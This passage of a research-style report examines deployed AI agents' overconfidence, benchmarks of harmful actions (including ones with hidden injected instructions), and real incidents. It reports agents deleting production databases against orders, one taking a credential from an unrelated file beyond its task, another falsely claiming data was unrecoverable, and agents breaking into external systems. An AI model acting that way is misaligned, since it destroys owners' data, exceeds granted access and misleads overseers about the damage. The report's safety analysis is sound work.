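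A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the project but could not run code. During the attempt, it saw the work completed after a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished solution. In a variation on this review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

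| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 22 percent of the tasks, but when it reviewed the finished solutions, it estimated a 77 percent chance of success on average. The other two models were also far too optimistic. Their reviews barely distinguished good solutions from bad ones, with AUROC values between 0.51 and 0.58.

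Estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished work, even though the agent had less information. The difference appeared in all three models but was not statistically significant for any of them. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible solution reassures the agent. On one task, the agent first gave a 45 percent chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, that the project files could not confirm the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy solution, it raised the estimate to 82 percent, but the solution failed.

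The agents' confidence fell during the work by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, and average confidence in the two groups stayed within five points of each other. A company that stopped its agents whenever their confidence dropped would have been about as likely to interrupt a task that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model. It lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly twice the cost per review. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence almost equally on good and bad solutions, so a simple correction to the original estimates would have worked better. The other two models lowered their confidence more on bad solutions, but with only 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

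A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. When the researchers turned the models' estimates from before the attempt into predictions of success or failure, all three models agreed on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

These results come from hard programming tasks and models released in late 2025. Newer models solve more such tasks, which narrows the gap between confidence and success even if their self-assessment has not improved. The study also asked for an estimate every time, whereas a deployed agent usually acts without being asked for one.

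### A rule to act alone above 70 percent

A company might let an agent act alone whenever its stated confidence is at least 70 percent and send everything else to a person. If the agent were well calibrated, at least 70 percent of the actions it took alone would succeed.

In the ordinary reviews that Kaddour and colleagues ran, the models gave 72 percent of failed solutions a confidence of 70 percent or more. The three models failed 216 of 300 attempts, so the rule would have let about 155 failures through without human review. Telling the models to look for bugs lowered the share to 45 percent, but the rule would still have let through about 97 failures. It would also have sent many good solutions for review, because successes and failures received similar scores. A higher threshold would not have helped with Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores clustered near 100 percent whether or not the solution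 succeeded.

The right threshold also depends on what a mistake costs. Let B be the benefit of a correct action taken without a person, L the loss from a wrong one, and p the true probability that the action is correct. Acting alone is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (L + B).

If an unsupervised refund saves the shop $4 of a worker's time and a wrong one costs $76, the agent should be at least 95 percent confident before issuing a refund on its own. If deleting an old database saves an engineer $50 of work and deleting the wrong one costs $1 million, the threshold is 99.995 percent. A few hundred test tasks are too few to verify a model's confidence to that precision, so even a much better calibrated agent would need another safeguard for irreversible actions.

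### Attempts to improve the signal

A single confidence score can combine an agent's doubt about how to do something with its doubt about what the user wants, and the two call for different responses. If a worker requests a refund when two orders are open, the refund is easy, and the only doubt is which order the worker meant. Matsnev therefore has the agent report its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request as separate numbers at each step. If the uncertainty passes a set threshold, the software asks the user a question instead of taking the planned action.

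He tested this with five models in simulated online shopping and household tasks, after removing necessary details from half of the requests. He combined the share of unclear requests that the agent asked about and the share of its questions that were justified into one score. In the household tasks, this score was on average 73 percent higher across the models than with a single confidence number. The method needs only a change to the prompt, so a company can use it with a model it does not control. It cannot help when a request seems clear to the agent but rests on a false assumption about the system.

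Training can improve calibration more directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model with seven billion parameters for accurate predictions at every step of a simulated household task. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for eventual success and 0 for failure, the reward is

1 − (c − Y)².

This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability. If an attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, the model receives an average of 0.79 for stating 30 percent and 0.43 for stating 90 percent.

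Training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. The model mainly learned to recognise, from the first step, which tasks it would probably fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which a company would need to know before allowing a particular action. Hathidara used one training run for each version of the reward, and it is uncertain whether the improvement would carry over to larger models or to work with real company systems.

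Accurate confidence in each step does not determine how often an agent will complete a long task without a mistake. Suppose each task takes 50 steps and the agent is correctly 98 percent confident in each step. If the errors are independent, it will complete about 36 percent of its tasks without a mistake (0.98^50). If all the errors fall in the same few tasks, it could complete 98 percent without a mistake. If each task contains exactly one error, it will complete none without a mistake.

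*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict the outcome better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run, when an agent may already have made changes that are hard to undo.

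### Harmful actions in SABER

None of these confidence studies measured damage. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) placed coding agents in 716 simulated projects with files, databases and change histories, each in an isolated container, and checked what the agents did. Every request seemed reasonable, but carrying it out carelessly would destroy data, leak a secret or weaken a security control.

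In 289 of the tasks, an attacker had hidden malicious instructions in the project. Another 186 had no attacker, but the agent could choose between safe and dangerous methods, such as changing one part of a database or resetting all of it. The remaining 241 contained warnings the agent could find by looking around, such as a note in a project file showing that the database was in live use.

The 13 models caused harm in 54.7 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) to 84.7 percent (DeepSeek-R1) of runs. These rates exclude runs in which the agent failed without doing harm or refused a task it could have done safely. Including them lowers the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 47 percent.

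On average, the models caused harm in 68.3 percent of the tasks without an attacker, almost as often as in those with hidden instructions (70.1 percent). The rate was highest, at 82.5 percent, where the project contained warnings. Hu and colleagues attribute nearly half of the harmful runs to a misunderstanding of the task. In at least 91 percent of each model's harmful runs, the agent never stopped the task on safety grounds. Some of those agents may have expressed doubt while carrying on, so this is only a rough measure of confident error.

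SABER's scoring probably overstates the harm. It relies mainly on rules that search for dangerous commands, and a language model can add violations to those the rules find but cannot remove any. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the scoring in *Shall We Approve?* and found false alarms. The scoring had counted checking a script for syntax errors as running it, and a database column named "would_delete" as a deletion. Correcting such errors lowered the harmful rate of a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, from 22.9 to 19.7 percent of all judged tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a rate of 52.7 percent under the corrected scoring.

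The audit also suggests that some newer models are much safer. The earlier GLM-5 caused harm in about 63 percent of all its runs in the original study, compared with 22.9 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash under the same uncorrected rules. The comparison is rough because the two studies used slightly different tasks. A rate of one in five is still high for an agent with access to live data, although the designers built every task around a hazard, and ordinary work contains far fewer hazards. Neither study gave the tasks to human engineers, so the results cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than people at this work.

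### Losses in production

Several companies have had this kind of error in production systems. In the table, the mistaken assumption is inferred from the agent's actions because it can't be observed directly.

| Case | Mistaken assumption | Access the agent used | Action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Unclear | The application's own database access | Deleted a production database during a freeze on changes | The user restored it with a rollback |
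| AWS, December 2025 (disputed) | Rebuilding the environment was an acceptable repair | An engineer's role, with broader permissions than expected | Reportedly deleted and recreated the environment | Service returned after a reported 13 hours |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | A file described only temporary resources | The owner's cloud account | Destroyed the production infrastructure | The cloud provider restored the database about a day later |
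| PocketOS, April 2026 | The storage belonged only to a test system | A token it found in an unrelated file | Deleted the production storage | The hosting company recovered the data days later |

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software for people who may not be programmers. The agent deleted a database with records on about 1,200 executives while the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application, although he had told it to change nothing. According to the software engineer Jack Vanlightly, the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The false advice was more dangerous than the deletion because it could have made the loss permanent. Replit responded by separating its customers' development and production databases.

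Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that keeps a record of everything it has created. Grigorev had changed computers and the record was missing, so the agent began to duplicate existing resources. He told it to remove the duplicates and supplied the old record. But that record described the live course platform, and when the agent used it to run Terraform's "destroy" command, the command deleted the platform's automatic backups and its database, which contained two and a half years of students' work.

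The agent in Grigorev's account did signal some doubt. It had earlier advised him to keep the two websites' infrastructure separate, and he overruled it to save a little money. It also explained why it was going to use Terraform for the clean-up, and he did not stop it because the explanation sounded logical. The plausible plan reassured him, much as plausible code had reassured the reviewing agents in the programming tests. Amazon's support staff found a backup that he could not see.

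### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the program Cursor, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that two credentials did not match. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane reports that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and deleted the production database with a single request. The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene.

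The data eventually came back, but losing it still caused harm. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients reconstruct the missing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database but were still being billed.

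Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on whether tokens could be restricted. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. He complains that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so each one gives complete control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including some limited to one project and one environment, and that Crane's had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the token creation process made the broad one the easiest choice.

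The two statements contradict each other more about environments than about operations. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act. He also mentions finer control over what a program can do, but only for outside applications that users connect through a separate login system. A token for a single test environment would probably have prevented the deletion, but his list does not include a token that can only manage domains.

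The accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they were written at different times. Crane published his about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all of it, as Abdelwahab reports and Tom's Hardware confirmed. Crane believed that the deletion had also destroyed the recent backups, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only appeared to be unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate copies elsewhere for disasters. Backups that nobody could find were still of little use to a client with customers waiting at the counter. Railway now delays deletions requested by programs, as it already did for those made by hand.

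### The disputed outage at AWS

The evidence is weaker for the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, repair a system in December 2025. People familiar with the incident told the newspaper that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption.

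Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error. It said misconfigured access controls had given an engineer broader permissions than expected, and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It added that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one region. Amazon also announced extra safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gains access to production systems.

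Amazon's denial is about responsibility and does not rule out that an agent carried out the deletion. Both accounts may be accurate if an over-privileged agent chose a drastic repair that its permissions should have prevented. But Amazon has an interest in protecting its product's reputation, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about the permissions, which Amazon admits were too broad, than about Kiro's judgement.

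### Why written instructions did not prevent the deletions

Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules. Both agents had these instructions in context and deleted the data anyway.

An owner's rule is only more text in the model's context. It makes some actions less likely, but it does not remove the permission to take them. Railway's servers received a valid token and a request to delete a volume, not PocketOS's rules, and they carried out the request. Crane draws the same conclusion and wants the companies that run the underlying services to enforce such limits.

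A model also has to recognise that a rule applies. One of the rules at PocketOS prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, but the agent deleted the volume with a web request. Most people would understand that a ban on overwriting code also covers deleting the company's database, but the rule's wording did not include this. If its owners had listed web requests too, the agent might still have found another destructive method they had not thought of.

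Another weakness of rules such as "never guess" or "ask if you are unsure" is that they only take effect when the model recognizes that it is guessing. An agent that is sure a production volume is a test volume sees no reason to ask. The programming tests suggest that this is common, since the reviewing agents assigned high confidence to most of the solutions that failed.

SABER offers some related evidence, because the agents caused the most harm in projects that contained warnings. But those warnings were clues in the surroundings, so the results don't show how often an agent will disobey a direct order. Instructions can still be worth writing, since an explicit instruction to prefer the least privilege made most models more careful in the tests of tool choice described earlier. However, none became reliable enough to be trusted with an irreversible action because of that instruction alone.

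### What an agent's confession is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presents this reply as an admission on the record. Journalists covering such incidents often treat agents' replies the same way.

The model generated the reply in response to his question, when its context contained the safety rules, the commands it had run, and angry messages from the user about a lost database. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation of that context, whatever led to the deletion. The model had no stored record of its reasons for the deletion. If the software had saved the model's reasoning text from before the deletion, that would be better evidence, although even that text may leave out whatever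 determined the action.

Parts of a confession can still be checked. Logs record the command, the token and the time of the request, and an investigator can compare the agent's description with them. No log could confirm or refute the agent's claim that it "guessed". An agent's account can be wrong even on a matter of fact, as when the Replit agent wrongly said that a rollback was impossible. Kaddour and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, mention some evidence that models have a limited awareness of their own internal states. A claim to have guessed may therefore sometimes be right, but this evidence gives an investigator no way of telling when.

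People also misremember their motives and invent justifications, but an employer can question an employee again, compare the answers with what colleagues saw, and hold the employee to them. A model may give a different explanation each time someone asks, and will often accept one that the question suggests. An incident report should therefore rely on the logs, permissions and instructions, and record the agent's explanation only as something it produced afterwards.

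### An engineer's deletion at GitLab

People made this kind of mistake long before agents did. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab was trying to fix replication from the company's main database to a secondary one. He meant to empty the secondary database's directory so that replication could restart, but he ran the command on the main database server. He noticed and stopped it within a second or two, but by then only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained.

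According to GitLab's public account of the incident, the regular backups had also not been working, because the backup program did not match the database version. The emails that should have warned the staff never arrived. The company recovered most of the data only because an engineer had happened to make a copy for testing about six hours earlier. The website was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

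In both the GitLab and PocketOS cases, a person or an agent with broad permissions mistook a production system for another one and ran a destructive command without confirmation, and the owners then found that they could not rely on their backups. None of these conditions is specific to AI. GitLab also permanently lost some data, while PocketOS eventually recovered everything. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 also mixed up production and test systems.

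GitLab's engineer knew the difference between production and staging and still typed the command in the wrong window, which weakens Abdelwahab's argument that a human knows this difference while an agent often does not. His point that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help is stronger. The GitLab engineer did this, and although it saved little of the database, his colleagues knew at once what had happened and could start looking for a copy. In the Replit case, the agent's false account of the damage could have delayed or prevented the recovery.

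The PocketOS agent also obtained its access in a way that is unusual for an honest mistake. GitLab's engineer used permissions he held for that job, whereas the agent met an obstacle, searched unrelated files for a credential, and used it for a purpose the credential's owner had never intended. An employee who did this would normally know they were exceeding their authority, and many would ask first. An agent can do it during a routine repair, so the agent's owner has to assume it may use any credential it can find.

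People and agents also differ in how they learn from such mistakes. The GitLab engineer is unlikely to forget which server he was on, but the agent's apology changed nothing in the model, so another company's copy could make the same assumption the next day. To prevent a repeat, someone has to retrain the model, change its instructions or stored notes, or remove the permission.

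## Action speed: how much an agent does before anyone can stop it

The damage from a mistake also depends on how often an agent repeats it before someone intervenes. A support worker who misreads the refund policy might issue a dozen wrong refunds before a colleague notices. An agent with the same misreading could issue thousands in that time, and so could an agent following an injected instruction.

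### Rate, copies and hours

An agent's speed depends on how many actions one copy takes per minute, how many copies work at once, and how long they work without a pause. Multiplying the three gives the total:

actions = rate per copy × number of copies × minutes worked.

Suppose one copy of the refund agent settles two complaints a minute, four times as many as an experienced worker. But if the shop runs 500 copies, they settle 1,000 complaints a minute. The shop can start those copies in an afternoon, whereas hiring 500 people would take months. Because the copies share a model and instructions, many of them may also misread the policy in the same way.

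An agent can work through nights and weekends, when most of the people who might notice a problem and stop it are at home. A worker who leaves at 6 p.m. on Friday makes no more mistakes until 9 a.m. on Monday, but one copy of the agent would settle 7,560 complaints in those 63 hours.

The number of tool calls can be a poor measure of damage, because one call may change a single record or a whole table. The number of records, payments or files the agent affects each minute is a better measure.

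### Damage before the stop

Let R be the number of records within the agent's reach, r the number that all its copies together damage per minute, and T the time to stop in minutes. Then

damage before the stop = the smaller of R and r × T.

An agent can damage only the records it can reach, and only as many as it has time to change before someone stops it. Suppose an agent can change 200,000 customer records and the company needs 30 minutes to stop it. At 2 records a minute it damages 60, and at 1,000 a minute it damages 30,000. The table also shows what happens if the company responds faster or gives the agent access to fewer records.

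| Records damaged per minute | 200,000 in reach, 30 minutes to stop | 200,000 in reach, 5 minutes to stop | 1,000 in reach, 30 minutes to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| All at once, through one command | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 |

Faster detection helps only if the company stops the agent before it has damaged every record in reach. Damaging them all takes R / r minutes, which is 200 minutes at 1,000 records a minute and about 69 days at 2 a minute. A company that usually takes a day to notice a problem would save no records from the faster agent by cutting that delay to 12 hours. It would have to cut it to less than 3 hours and 20 minutes.

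When a single command covers every record, nobody can realistically respond in time, so the only way to limit the loss is to reduce the number of records the agent can access. With the slow agent, a faster response does limit the damage. It gets through only 60 records in 30 minutes, so cutting its access from 200,000 records to 1,000 makes no difference in that time.

The time to stop an agent includes the time it takes to notice the problem, decide that it justifies interrupting the agent's work, and withdraw the agent's access in a way that takes effect immediately. An agent that processes 1,000 records a minute will process another 10,000 during a ten-minute discussion about whether to switch it off. An alarm that sounds after one minute helps little if the decision takes another 29.

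The formula doesn't account for how often the agent is wrong. If 1 percent of its actions are wrong, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a minute damages only about 10 records a minute. The formula also leaves out that an agent's reach may grow during the incident if it finds another credential, as the PocketOS agent did. Finally, it counts a record that the company can restore from a backup the same as one lost for good.

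It also treats the rate and the time to stop as independent, although a fast agent may be easier to catch. A burst of 1,000 changes a minute stands out in a log, while an employee who copies three customer files a day may never attract attention. A company that watched for unusual rates and acted on them would therefore prevent some of the extra damage that speed makes possible.

### Measured rates and delays

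The incidents with published rates or dates differ in whether a language model chose the actions and whether anyone had delegated the access.

| Incident | Did a language model choose the actions? | Had anyone delegated the access? | What the published record gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | No | Yes | Rate, time to stop and financial loss |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Yes | No | Approximate peak request rate |
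| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | No | Number of agents and delay before OpenAI traced them |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Yes | No | Delay before discovery and notification |

None of them involves a language model that used delegated privileges at a measured rate, so the evidence on how quickly an over-privileged agent could cause harm at work is indirect.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012, SMARS began trading out of control. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's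 findings.

In the days before the failure, Knight installed new code on the SMARS servers, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work. The missed server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on.

The old function originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked this to another part of the program and did not retest the function. So when orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, the function kept sending orders to the market no matter how many shares it had already traded.

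SMARS produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 89,000 trades a minute. Knight lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about an error in SMARS. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring program also fell behind when trading was heavy, and it did not display the limits that applied.

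Knight's staff therefore spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began to run the old function too. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions collected, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and sold short. These grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million might have acted within a second or so of the first wrong trades, before anyone could have read a warning. In the formula, an enforced limit reduces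 the system's reach and does not depend on how quickly people respond.

The SEC concluded that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of market access.

Knight's loss is strong evidence that an automated system with real authority can do enormous damage in under an hour while experienced staff are watching. It does not show how fast an AI agent would act, because SMARS followed fixed instructions, whereas a language model has to generate text before each action. This normally makes an agent far slower than 89,000 actions a minute, but it could come closer to that rate by writing or starting an ordinary program that repeats an action for it.

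### Request rates in an attacker's campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the best-known figures for the speed of a language-model agent outside a test. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using copies of Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

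At the busiest times, the agents made thousands of requests, at sustained rates of several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its shorter summary of the campaign, and corrected this the next day. The original rate was about a thousand times higher. At that rate, an agent would get through the 200,000 records in the earlier illustration in less than a minute and a half, rather than the many hours it would need at the corrected rate.

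The corrected rate seems to describe many copies working together, and the report gives no figure for a single copy. A request may only check whether a server responds, so several requests a second do not amount to several harmful actions a second. Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and the attackers had to check its results before using them.

The report's two worked examples show how the agents saved the attackers time. Finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours and the human operator two to ten minutes. Extracting information from a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. If Claude's shortest time in each example goes with the operator's shortest, and its longest with the operator's longest, Claude worked 18 to 30 times as long as the operator. One operator could in principle have kept about 20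 such jobs running at once.

Individual jobs still took hours, so much of the campaign's speed came from attacking several targets in parallel and working without supervision between human decisions. Anthropic estimates that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack.

The attackers had no delegated privileges in the organisations they attacked, so their agents had to find a way in and collect credentials before they could take anything. A company's own agent already has a valid login, so it could do comparable harm with far fewer requests. The campaign shows how quickly a group of agents can work against real systems, but a company cannot use the campaign's request rate to predict how much damage its own agent would do.

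### Delays at Hugging Face and Medicare

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and roughly 700 had joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Few organisations could assign 700 people to a task at short notice, so the number of agents deserves as much attention as the speed of each one.

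OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after they first got in.

Those nine days do not measure how long it took to stop the agents. Willison explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI connected its agents to the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had therefore acted before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

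The attack's average rate was surprisingly low. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). *Fortune* dates the attack from 9 to 13 July, probably because it includes preparations on other systems. Over five full days, that is about 2.4 actions a minute for all the agents together. The rate may have been higher in short bursts, and the count may be incomplete because it appeared a month before METR published the number of agents. Still, the low average suggests that persistence contributed more to the attack's success than a high rate did. Hugging Face emphasised how many approaches agents can test and how quickly they replace those that fail. It added that agents also increase the amount of evidence defenders must interpret, which may offset some of the advantage defenders gain from a noisy attacker being easier to detect.

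The delay was much longer in Australia, where an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
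| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

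An earlier Information Age article, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, dates the access to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States at the time.

Neither organisation seems to have noticed the agent while it was in the portal. OpenAI found the incident later, while reviewing billions of past runs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had not detected the breach. The known harm was small. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

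An earlier email from OpenAI would not have changed what the agent read in June, but it would still have mattered because the same weakness remained open to anyone else who found it. The published dates show how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed, but not how fast this agent worked or how long it could have continued.

### Single commands and long sequences

A destructive command runs equally fast whether a person or an agent issues it. A GitLab engineer deleted nearly all of a 300-gigabyte database in a second or two, and the PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume in nine seconds. An agent's speed makes little difference to the damage in such cases, so neither incident is evidence that agents are dangerous because they are fast.

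Speed matters most when harm builds up over a long sequence of decisions, because information about a mistake often arrives late. Suppose the first complaint about a wrong refund reaches a shop after an hour. A worker who issues 30 refunds an hour has made at most 30 mistakes, while 500 copies of an agent, each issuing 120 an hour, could have made 60,000. Requiring a person to approve every refund would limit the agent to the approver's pace, but it would also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

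Later actions can also compound an earlier mistake. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, describes an agent that tries to repair a faulty service and makes the fault worse with each step. People do this too, as Knight's staff did when they removed the working code, but an agent can make more such attempts before anyone asks what it is doing.

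Speed is a greater risk in an agent than in an ordinary program because a short trial is weaker evidence of what the agent will do next. Programs have been faster than people for decades, and nobody regards an employee's script that changes 1,000 records a minute as a new kind of insider risk. The script applies the same rule to every record, so an engineer who tries it on a few typical records learns a good deal about what it will do to the rest. But an agent makes a new decision for each record and may treat the eleventh differently from the first ten. It may also complete the next thousand actions before anyone has checked the first hundred.

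### Why 67 days and nine seconds are not comparable

The organisations in Ponemon's study took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, but comparing these times doesn't show how much faster an agent acts than a human insider. Containment includes investigation, which may take weeks even when the harmful act lasted a moment, while the nine seconds cover only the execution of one command.

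The gap between agents and people shrinks or disappears when the comparison uses the same kind of time for both. A person can delete a database as fast as an agent can. Incidents involving agents can also take a long time to resolve: PocketOS waited days for its data, OpenAI needed nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack, and Services Australia heard about the Medicare breach after 83 days. There is no average for agents comparable to Ponemon's 67 days, and three well-publicised incidents are too few to estimate one.

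Ponemon's figure therefore cannot show that agents cause harm faster than people. The case for treating speed as a separate risk depends on how much an agent can do within a response time that a company already considers acceptable. If an employee wrongly changes one record every two minutes, a company that takes an eight-hour working day to respond will have 240 records to correct. In the earlier illustration, an agent changing 1,000 records a minute would have changed all 200,000 in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

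## What limits the damage: permissions, approval and recovery

A company that can't stop an agent in time can still limit the damage by withholding permissions, having a person approve the agent's actions, or keeping a way to reverse them. The most direct evidence on permissions and recovery comes from databases, and the best figures on approval come from programming.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) asked whether the model, the permissions or the database product decides how much a mistake destroys. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any data, but added other analyses after seeing the first results. These post hoc analyses are weaker evidence, because examining the same data in many ways will turn up some patterns by chance.

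### Scripted mistakes and live agents

The researchers built a database for a fictional online shop, with separate live and test data, and marked every 50th live record as protected. They counted a permanent loss if a protected record was still missing or wrongly altered after they had tried the database product's own recovery features.

In the first layer of the study, a script, not an AI model, made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a whole table, changing every row, or cleaning up the live data instead of the test data. It made them in four database systems (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite) under five permission settings, with and without a backup.

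The second layer consisted of 9,468 trials in which agents built on six small open-weight models worked on nine products. Most tasks contained a hazard that the request did not mention. One task was to free disk space. Another was to remove every table not on a list, and the list omitted a backup copy of the orders. The researchers compared each product's default access, usually an administrator account, with a least-privilege account based on the vendor's documentation. They prepared no backups for these trials, so this layer tests only the recovery features that are on by default.

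### Backups and permissions in the scripted layer

Without a backup, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and product permanently destroyed protected records, but none did with the minimum backup that each vendor documents. For most products, that backup was a copy of the data plus a log of later changes, which the owner can replay up to the moment before the mistake.

This result shows that the vendors' instructions work, but a real company would probably recover less. The researchers made each backup just before the mistake, so there was no legitimate work in between to lose. SQLite has no change log to replay, so a company restoring the previous night's copy would lose the day's orders. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restoration, so an owner should also check the list of accounts after an incident.

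The permission settings were less effective. Besides least privilege, Kaya and colleagues tested a denylist, a filter that blocks commands matching known dangerous patterns before they reach the database. The table covers the three products with user accounts and counts only mistakes that caused permanent loss under default access.

| Type of mistake | Cases | Prevented by least privilege | Prevented by the stronger denylist |
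|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting whole tables | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Cleaning up live data instead of test data | 3 | 0 | 0 |

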